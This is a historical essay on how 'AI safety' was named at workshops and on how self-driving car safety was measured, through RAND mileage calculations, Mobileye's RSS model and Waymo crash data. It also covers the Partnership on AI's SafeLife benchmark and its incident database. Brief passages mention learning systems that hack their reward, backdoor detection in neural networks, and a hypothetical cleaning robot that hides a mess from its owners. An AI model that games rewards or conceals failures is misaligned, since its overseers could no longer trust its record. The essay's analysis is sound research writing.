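Workshops are better evidence than papers of what researchers called their subject, because organisers have to pick a name that will attract the right people. Three workshops at NIPS, the large machine-learning conference renamed NeurIPS in 2018, are relevant.

The first, the NeurIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, took place in Barcelona in December 2016. Its organisers asked when a system that has performed well in the past will continue to do so, and called the answer critical to the safety of "self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants". One of them, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot as an example.

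Steinhardt had used almost the same pair of examples in April 2016 in *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2016), the call for papers for an earlier edition of the workshop. The workshop returned to ICML the following year as *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. A car and a surgical robot can both kill someone through an error of perception or control, and neither example requires the reader to have an opinion about superintelligence.

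The topics went further than the examples. In the call for the Barcelona meeting, *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, Steinhardt (2016) listed five: robustness, awareness of the system's own limits, adaptation, monitoring and value learning. Under value learning, he asked how to make sure that a system reflects the values of the people who use it, which is an alignment question. The version of the abstract in the conference programme leaves out only this topic, although "adaptation" now covers new objectives as well as new situations. The organisers may have dropped value learning for lack of space.

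The workshop's sponsors included the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with an interest in catastrophic risks, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which was founded to study human extinction. The organisers' published abstract discussed reliability, with a car as the first example. CSER, however, described the 29 papers as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and said the event had encouraged leading researchers to publish on the subject.

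This is some evidence for a deliberate choice of words, but it doesn't show that organisers mentioned cars to hide their real interest. Most of the technical problems on the list do apply to cars, and an organiser could sincerely care about both. Still, mentioning a car in the first paragraph of a call for papers doesn't prove that the writer thought of AI safety as a branch of road safety.

A separate workshop on the same day dealt with cars themselves. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) lists the reliability workshop in Room 113 and the transport workshop in Rooms 124 and 125, so no one could attend both in full. None of the roughly fifty workshops in the book's two-day schedule has "safety" in its title.

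In the abstract for the NeurIPS workshop *Machine Learning for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, the organisers asked in one paragraph how to achieve "near-zero fatality", manage traffic and increase capacity at rush hour. They treated safety as one engineering requirement beside efficiency, control and capacity. For the second edition, the *2017 NIPS Workshop on Machine Learning for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2017), they added a question about making perception robust enough for safe driving and said they expected at least 150 participants. In a talk that year, *On Autonomous Driving* (2017), Sertac Karaman of MIT recalled his team's part in a DARPA race for driverless cars and presented research on depth estimation and end-to-end learning for driving.

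By the third edition, NeurIPS's *NIPS Workshop on Machine Learning for Intelligent Transportation Systems 2018* (2018), the organisers were asking how to decide when a system is safe enough to deploy. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, had tried to answer that question with a formal model. The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in any of the three abstracts. The series later became NeurIPS's *Machine Learning for Autonomous Driving*, still named after its application, and reached its seventh edition in 2022.

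*AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), published by the Future of Life Institute, shows how someone on the alignment side divided up the conference programme. Viktoriya Krakovna was pleased to find so much safety content. She classed a symposium on machine learning and the law and a workshop on interpretability as near-term AI safety, and thought the reliability workshop covered long-term problems as well. Her list of papers is explicitly about long-term safety, so cars would have been out of place there. But she did not mention the transport workshop, the only event devoted to preventing fatal accidents, even though she named other near-term events.

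The long-term papers Krakovna picked out included several on inferring what people want from their behaviour, one on whether robots should have off switches, and two on exploring an environment without doing anything irreversible or catastrophic. Six months after *Concrete Problems* was published, she was already sorting some of these papers under names that match its list, such as scalable oversight and safe exploration.

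A year later, in December 2017, the alignment researchers had a NeurIPS workshop with "aligned" in its title, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the five organisers of the Barcelona workshop, Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud, helped to organise it. The organisers did not mention cars in the abstract. They compared AI systems with human agents, whose incentives often conflict with those of the people they work for, and observed that learning systems quite commonly "hack" the reward their designers have specified. They asked how to build systems that reliably do what a user intends and whose behaviour fits society's values. They still included reliability, but as the second of three challenges within alignment.

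The NeurIPS schedule for the day included talks on side effects and on safely interrupting groups of learning agents. Jan Leike spoke on *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) and Owain Evans on *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017). Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of research on adversarial examples, spoke on "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI", connecting robustness to alignment while other researchers were motivating it with traffic examples. A few months later he co-wrote the critique of the stop-sign example.

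### Safety engineers take up the term

People trained in safety engineering also used the phrase. In 2016 AAAI had asked the White House for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and in September 2018 the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering met in Västerås, Sweden, as part of SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on computer safety. The workshop's scope, published in CPS-VO's *WAISE 2018*, included standards, ethics and liability for accidents "involving, for example, autonomous cars". The next year's call, EasyChair's *WAISE 2019*, repeated the example. An event with "AI safety" in its name thus used cars as its first example, as one would expect if they were the default meaning.

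The accepted papers allow a more careful check. The list of titles in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018*, an index of computer-science publications, contains 17 papers for WAISE. Sorted by what their titles name, they divide as follows:

| Subject named in the title | Papers |
|---|---|
| Road vehicles or automated driving | 6 |
| Testing, uncertainty or robustness of machine learning in general | 5 |
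| Human values or artificial general intelligence | 2 |
| Moral responsibility, or explaining an agent's plans | 2 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 |

Road vehicles form the largest group, with just over a third of the papers. Adding the aircraft and the general work on testing gives 12 of 17 in the engineering sense. A title is a crude guide, since a paper on image classification in general may have used road scenes throughout, so six is probably a minimum for cars. One of the six has the title *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?*

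Of the two papers nearest to alignment, one is about the neuropsychology of human values and the other describes failures of advanced AI as a kind of mental disorder. Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir wrote the second with Roman Yampolskiy, who is known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence. Behzadan and Munir also contributed a paper on protecting learning agents from manipulation, which belongs in the general group, and the organisers accepted both of their papers under one heading.

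Other workshops at the same conference also covered vehicle safety that day. One on safety, security and privacy in automotive systems had six papers, several of them on attacks against the networks inside cars. Another, on safety assurance, also had six papers, two of them about automated vehicles. A group of researchers including Lucio Vismari and Rafia Inam presented a paper at the automotive workshop on simulating sensors to validate autonomous vehicles, and another at WAISE on differences between the mindsets of AI specialists and safety engineers. This suggests that the new label gave them a place to discuss where machine learning and safety engineering did not fit together, using the car as the case both professions knew.

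The organisers of AAAI's February 2018 workshop on dependable and secure machine learning relied less on the car as an example. They remarked in one sentence that an autonomous car may need a different level of trust from a system that recommends investments. Any other dangerous machine would have worked as well in that comparison.

The AAAI conference in Honolulu in January 2019 had a workshop on "Artificial Intelligence Safety", known as SafeAI. In the call for papers, EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, the organisers wrote that safety should be a design principle rather than an option, and widened the subject to different levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of liability. CSER, which also described the Barcelona papers as AI safety, listed the workshop's aims as safety engineering, ethically aligned design, and regulation and standards. The workshop had 22 papers, and the prize for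 the best went to an IBM Research team for a way of detecting backdoors in neural networks, which are hidden triggers that let an attacker make a network misbehave at will.

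## Measuring whether a self-driving car is safe enough

The National Science and Technology Council gave "safe" an unusually definite meaning by judging automated cars against the human death rate. Under this standard, a car is safe enough if it does no more harm per mile than human drivers do. Showing that a particular car meets the standard is much harder than stating it, because people drive so far between fatal crashes that a car could cover millions of miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

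### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At the time of the study, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance was 0.014, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

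The simplest test is to drive until the absence of deaths becomes convincing. If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $F$, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, because otherwise a car that kills at rate $F$ could too easily pass by luck. Therefore

$$(1-F)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{F}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles.}$$

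The approximation works because $\ln(1-F)$ is very close to $-F$ when $F$ is tiny. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock noted that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, rather than 95 per cent, which would reduce the distance with no deaths to about 64 million miles.

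Passing this test shows only that the rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate itself, testers have to observe some deaths. If $x$ people die, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the distance is

$$n=\frac{(1.96/0.2)^2}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 8.8\text{ billion miles,}$$

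or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Nobody could run this as a test before putting a car on sale, because it ends only when about 96 people have died.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20 per cent safer than people, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer was 11 billion miles. For a 5 per cent improvement it was 215 billion, which they called "almost ludicrous". Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances are shorter:

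| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The calculations assume that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others, although a mile of roadworks in the rain is riskier than a mile of empty motorway. They also assume that the car stays the same, although developers keep changing its software. Kalra and Paddock assumed a vehicle that can drive anywhere a person can, so they compared it with all American traffic, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the overall rate.

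Finally, Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly, though they acknowledged that it is not. By one estimate they cited, official figures miss 60 per cent of crashes and 25 per cent of injuries. The rate had also fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and they thought better vehicle design might reduce it further. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it rose instead, to 1.13 in 2018 and about 1.34 in 2022, so a car that only matched human drivers in 2022 would have failed the test RAND set in 2016.

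Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot schemes and regulations designed to change as evidence came in, but doubted that even all of these would settle the question of safety before the cars went on sale. They called their subject "reliability" or "autonomous vehicle safety" and, much like the officials who regulated automated cars, did not use the phrase "AI safety".

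### Mobileye's formal model

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye also rejected proof by mileage in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They thought society would not accept self-driving cars that killed as often as human drivers do, and that the rate would have to fall a thousandfold, from one death per million hours of driving to one per billion hours, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

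They estimated that showing a car merely matches human drivers would take more than 30 million miles of driving. This is far below RAND's 275 million, partly because their rounded fatality rate for human drivers was about three times as high. They also counted only the distance in which a human driver would cause one death on average, while RAND's test needs three times that distance. They proved that driving the shorter distance without a fatal accident can't reliably distinguish a dangerous car from a perfect one. If a car has a small probability $p$ of a fatal accident in each hour, the chance that it drives $1/p$ hours without one is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5 per cent.

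Their other complaints were more practical. A company that changes one line of the planning software has to start counting miles again, since other drivers may react to the new behaviour in ways nobody has seen. A company can also accumulate easy miles on empty roads. Simulation avoids the need to drive so far, but a simulator that accurately predicts accidents for one version of the software may be wrong about another, for example if the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. And a car that passes a list of test scenarios may have learned to handle only those scenarios.

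Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if another vehicle swerves into it. RSS therefore requires a car never to *cause* an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It expresses five rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

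For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{u^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right),\qquad u=v_r+a\rho$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time, and $u$ is the speed it could reach by the end of it.
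- $b_r$ is the least deceleration it must then achieve.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.
- Taking the maximum with 0 means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, in the worst case, where it is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 miles an hour), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the front car at no more than 8 m/s². The gap is then

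$$30+1+\frac{32^2}{8}-\frac{30^2}{16}=30+1+128-56.25=102.75\text{ metres,}$$

or about 3.4 seconds of driving.

If the gap shrinks below this distance, the rear car must keep to the acceleration limit during its response time and then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. The car starts at a safe distance, and a collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. From then on, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies again. The car can also respond to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions when one car follows another.

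RAND counted every death, whoever was at fault, whereas RSS defines safety by blame. Under RSS, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted this result because a car that had to allow for every pedestrian on the pavement jumping out could hardly drive in a city. But in principle, a fleet could follow the rules perfectly and still be in more fatal crashes than human drivers, for instance if its behaviour kept surprising them. Crash statistics would be needed to show this.

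### What the proof takes for granted

The proof holds for the chosen parameters, and small changes in them greatly change the required gap. In the example above, if the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², the gap falls from 102.75 to about 60 metres, which matches the two-second rule. If the front car might stop dead, the gap rises to 159 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, but that setting $b_f$ very high makes normal traffic impossible. They wanted regulators to choose the values, and suggested different ones for wet or icy roads. Regulators would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, because the proof doesn't determine that.

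*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined the problem in detail. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the work and employed Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted the model to succeed. The three presented the paper at SAFECOMP, and it cites a paper on driving conditions that Koopman had contributed to the SafeAI workshop that January. So at least one prominent specialist in car safety was taking his work to meetings with "AI safety" in their names.

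Koopman and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car can't predict how hard the car in front will brake, because that car's owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes. Its own braking is also uncertain, because its brakes may be hot, wet or worn. In the extreme case, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s, a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface would need a gap of more than half a kilometre. Other road users would not tolerate a car that kept that gap on a warm summer day.

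Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and proving a safe distance for each. The car estimates which set applies and switches between them. In near-freezing weather, for example, it would assume ice as it approached a bridge, without waiting to detect any. They admitted that this could look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argued that it separates what engineers can prove from what they must estimate. That separation makes the safety argument clearer, but the car's safety still depends on how often it picks the right set, which engineers need data to measure.

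Koopman and colleagues also found cases where the formula gives too small a gap, and added a term to cover them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had assumed that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to, in which case the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the two can collide while both are still moving. Suppose both are doing 30 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a one-second delay in which it does not accelerate. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car gains 2 metres during the delay and 2 more before the speeds are equal, so it will hit the front car if it starts less than 4 metres behind.

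Perception is a more serious difficulty, because the formula takes speeds and distances as given. A car that mistakes a white trailer for bright sky can follow RSS perfectly and still hit the trailer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this and proposed three sensing systems based on different technologies, with the car treating a situation as safe only if at least two of them classify it as safe. Suppose each system misses a real danger with probability at most $p$ per hour, and reports a false one with probability at most $p$. If the chance of two systems making the same kind of mistake together is at most $c$ times the product of their separate chances, then the probability that the combined system makes either mistake is at most $6cp^2$.

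If the systems fail independently, $c$ is 1, and a $p$ of one in 100,000 gives six in ten billion, which is within the target of one in a billion. Engineers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

The weak point is $c$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras can handle metal objects but struggle in bad weather. Fog may make a camera miss things but cause lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to detect things that are not there. This argument is plausible, but it does not measure $c$. If $c$ were 100, the bound would be sixty times too high. To measure $c$ directly, engineers would have to observe two systems failing together, which at these rates should happen about once in ten billion hours. Testing the perception system this way therefore has the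 same problem as proving safety by mileage.

Later researchers accepted a weaker kind of guarantee. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that Sayan Mitra's team devised "perception contracts", which limit how wrong a neural network may be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. The team can then give a statistical guarantee of the extent to which a network stays within that limit. The alignment community has also discussed RSS. The LessWrong forum post *proveably safe self driving cars* used it as an example of how proofs might make AI safe. The writer renamed the post after a reader suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions".

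### The record of driverless cars

By 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel to allow some of the comparisons RAND had described. It drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix alone in 2024, according to figures reproduced by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. That is nearly as far as RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would travel in a year of nonstop driving.

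The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's researchers divided crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types and compared them with human rates based on police reports and state mileage figures. Human Progress listed these reductions, most or all of them for crashes with a reported injury:

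| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% |
| With pedestrians | 92% |
| With cyclists | 82% |
| With motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side impact between vehicles | 74% |

All but the last of these reductions are larger than the overall reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's earlier study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in that study, which covered 7.1 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was 80 per cent lower and the rate of police-reported crashes 55 per cent lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and they were still 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent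 cars with modern safety aids, so Waymo's advantage does not come only from having newer cars.

Chance can't explain differences of this size. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 crashes that triggered an airbag over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78. Treating the human estimate as exact, as RAND did, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 22 for a count of 13, so the 83 per cent reduction could be anywhere from 71 to 91 per cent.

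An error in the estimate for human drivers would matter more, and that estimate is hard to get right because people often tell nobody about a scrape, whereas companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government. To address this in *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of all reported crashes, including those with a safety driver on board, were rated at least a "maybe". Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

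TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That implies about 64 Waymo crashes and, on the same simplifying assumption, an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent for the reduction. The 68 per cent estimate is probably the best single figure for ordinary crashes, because it comes from outside the company and is lower than most of Waymo's own.

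Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. The first figure is close to a measure of safety as defined by RSS, while RAND's approach would include both kinds of crash.

The advantage also varies by place. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gave the IIHS reductions as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies' cars. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's in San Francisco, though neither company had yet driven much more than a million miles there without a driver. IIHS complained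 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others.

RAND was right about deaths but, in practice, too pessimistic about injuries. Its injury figures assumed a 20 per cent improvement, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That distance is just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's simplest test for deaths, which a fleet passes only if nobody dies. It is about 3 per cent of the distance RAND calculated for estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent. Waymo has also changed its software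 many times over those miles, so the total does not describe any one version of the car.

### Why the method suits cars

RAND's calculation needs a unit of use, a harm that people can count, and a human rate for comparison. Driving has all three in miles, crashes and a century of road statistics. Even so, the comparison is easy to get wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reported 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, but warned against comparing the two. The incidents came from several places and included near misses and software faults, while the miles were only those driven in California.

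RSS depends less on statistics and more on knowledge of the task. Its designers could write down the physics of braking and draw on traffic law and custom to decide who should give way.

A general-purpose model may write a program for one user and discuss symptoms with the next, so it has no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile driven. A billion harmless answers to easy questions are little evidence of how it handles dangerous ones, just as a billion miles on empty roads would be little evidence of how a car handles a busy junction. It is also unclear what human baseline to use, since the alternative to the model might be a doctor, a search engine or no help at all. And if someone follows bad advice months later, the harm may never be recorded.

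Generality is a bigger obstacle to measuring safety than AI as such. A system that only looks for tumours in one kind of scan has a known task, can be compared with radiologists, and makes errors that later tests can reveal. Even in a narrow system, though, the disasters that most worry alignment researchers might not be measurable. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no rate to measure, and RAND's calculation shows that the absence of a rare event so far is little reassurance. When failures look deliberate, the count itself may also be wrong, because the cleaning robot that hides a mess from its owners would have an excellent record.

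## Industry bodies and research centres

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The announcement came three months after the Pittsburgh workshop and two weeks before the White House's policy report. Apple was not part of it, although Partnership on AI's *About Us*, a later account, lists Apple among the founders. No carmaker took part, but Google was developing a self-driving car. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote on behalf of DeepMind that AI needed new models of open collaboration and accountability.

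Suleyman and Eric Horvitz, who had spoken in Pittsburgh, co-chaired the new body. The Future of Life Institute reported the news the next day under the headline "The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe". In the press release it quoted, the companies instead emphasized areas that AI could improve, listing health care, education, manufacturing, home automation and, last, transportation.

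By May 2017, when the research institute Data & Society (2017) joined, the Partnership had organised its work into seven themes, the first of which was "Safety-Critical AI". "Safety-critical" is an old engineering term for systems whose failure can injure or kill, and it describes where people use AI rather than what kind of AI they use. On its website in about 2021, the Partnership gave health care and transportation as examples of such areas and hoped that AI would prevent "thousands of needless deaths" there. But it added that systems which replace human decisions must be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect.

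The theme's title and examples came from engineering, but its central requirement used the vocabulary of alignment. The Partnership also listed "containment" among the properties it wanted to study, a word alignment researchers use for keeping a capable system from acting outside its test environment. The only specific mention of cars came under another theme, collaboration between people and AI, where the example was a system that helps drivers avoid crashes.

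Partnership on AI's working group on safety first met in May 2018, according to *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018). Its chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. In its charter, *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), the group called safety an urgent short-term question in medicine, transportation, engineering and computer security, and a "pressing longer-term question" because more capable systems would have to fit the needs and expectations of the people they affect. The members used "AI safety" for the whole subject without specifying which part they meant.

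### A benchmark and a database

The group's charter had mentioned benchmarks and datasets as possible results of its work, and the Partnership later produced a benchmark and a dataset. Wainwright and Eckersley, who both worked for the Partnership by then, built a test for negative side effects in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had illustrated this problem with a robot knocking over a vase.

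SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living square survives only if two or three are. These rules produce patterns that stand still, blink, travel or collapse when something touches them. An AI agent moves around the grid adding and removing living squares. It earns three points for each living square it creates in a blue target area, one point for each red square it removes, and one point for reaching the exit.

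Green patterns stand near the targets and are worth nothing. The environment tests whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to. Wainwright and Eckersley insisted on this because designers can't list every fragile thing an agent might encounter. An explicit penalty for touching green would be easy to learn but would teach the agent nothing about other fragile things.

The researchers scored the damage by comparing the grid after the agent's visit with the grid as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. They measured the difference as the smallest total penalty for turning one arrangement into the other, where moving a living square by $k$ steps carries a penalty of $\tanh(k/5)$. The penalty is about 0.2 for moving a square one step, about 0.76 for moving it five steps, and 1 for destroying it.

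The agents were trained only to earn points. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents stopped wandering about, but further gains in skill did not make them any safer. In one test, an agent could reach the exit through a fragile green pattern or through a chaotic yellow one that would soon have grown back. The green route was easier to walk, so training for points alone favoured it.

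The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for changing things. But the designer must decide what counts as a change, and each choice of comparison has a drawback:

- **The world as it was at the start.** This blames the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Agents trained this way preferred to destroy the sources of new life, so that nothing could alter the grid.
- **The world as it would have been without the agent.** This seems fairer, but it requires a full simulation, and an agent may learn to cancel out its own good work.
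- **The world if the agent stopped acting now.** Wainwright and Eckersley pointed out in a footnote that an agent driving a car might then decide that the least disruptive thing to do was to take its hands off the wheel.

With a mild penalty the agents still did considerable damage, and with a heavy one they did almost nothing at all. A car appears in the argument only in the footnote, as a warning about a badly chosen objective. SafeLife belongs to the alignment sense of "AI safety", although it came out of a programme whose stated examples were health care and transportation. Other researchers used it in the same way. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used the benchmark to test for side effects, a problem it traced to Amodei and his co-authors.

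The Partnership's other product, the AI Incident Database, took its method from aviation. McGregor (2020) introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* as a public collection of reports about AI systems that had caused harm or nearly done so. Airlines and regulators record both accidents, in which people die or suffer serious harm, and incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. McGregor credited this practice with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The White House's policy report had recommended similar sharing of near misses for self-driving cars, and McGregor wanted it for every use of AI.

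His second model was the catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities, which numbers each flaw so that everyone can refer to the same one. The AI database numbers incidents in the same way. Incident 3, for example, covers the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 and originally grouped 18 separate reports. The database held more than 1,000 reports when it opened.

McGregor mentioned transportation first among the dangers, citing the official investigation of the 2016 crash in which an assisted-driving system failed to detect a trailer. In one of his examples of how people might use the database, the designer of a self-driving car looks up incident 36, in which a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her picture on the side of a bus. The designer then adds such pictures to the car's safety tests. The database's method came from safety engineering, but its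 contents went far beyond physical harm. Incident 1 is about unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, and other examples involve policing, recruitment and a mistranslated greeting that led to an arrest.

One reason for the database's broad definition of harm was the Partnership's structure. Technology companies funded it but shared control of the board with civil-society groups, and members found it hard to agree on what was wrong with a system. They had been unable even to endorse a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, because some of them doubted that anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. McGregor therefore let each group add its own labels to the incidents.

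The AI Incident Database kept growing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives its size as more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 sources, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counted 874 separate incidents as of January 2025. Since most reports come from the news media, the totals reflect what journalists find interesting and can't be used to measure how often AI causes harm.

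### Organisations for vehicles

Companies set up other bodies specifically for self-driving cars. In April 2016, five months before the Partnership, Google, Ford, Volvo, Uber and Lyft formed the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. Fortune (2016) reported that the group would press for federal action and that David Strickland, a former head of the national highway safety agency, would be its spokesman.

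In *Testimony of David L. Strickland* (2017), Strickland told a congressional subcommittee that 35,092 people had died on American roads in 2015 and that driver error caused an estimated 94 per cent of crashes. He said self-driving vehicles would "remove human error from the driving process entirely" and so were very likely to save lives. He asked Congress to exempt more of them from rules that assumed a human driver, provided they were equally safe. His argument did not account for software errors, and as the RAND researchers had shown, self-driving cars had not yet driven enough miles to compare those errors with human ones. Strickland never mentioned artificial intelligence. He treated safety mainly as a reason to allow the cars on the road, whereas the Partnership had treated it as a condition that AI had to meet.

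Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a public-information campaign, launched on 7 January 2019 at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas (PAVE, 2019). Its first co-chairs were Audi and the National Safety Council, an American nonprofit. They promised workshops where the public could try the technology and policymakers could learn about it. The founders wanted to separate fact from rumour and speculation, which suggests they thought the public had the wrong idea of self-driving cars. In its launch statement, PAVE wrote of "automated vehicles" throughout and did not use the phrase "AI safety".

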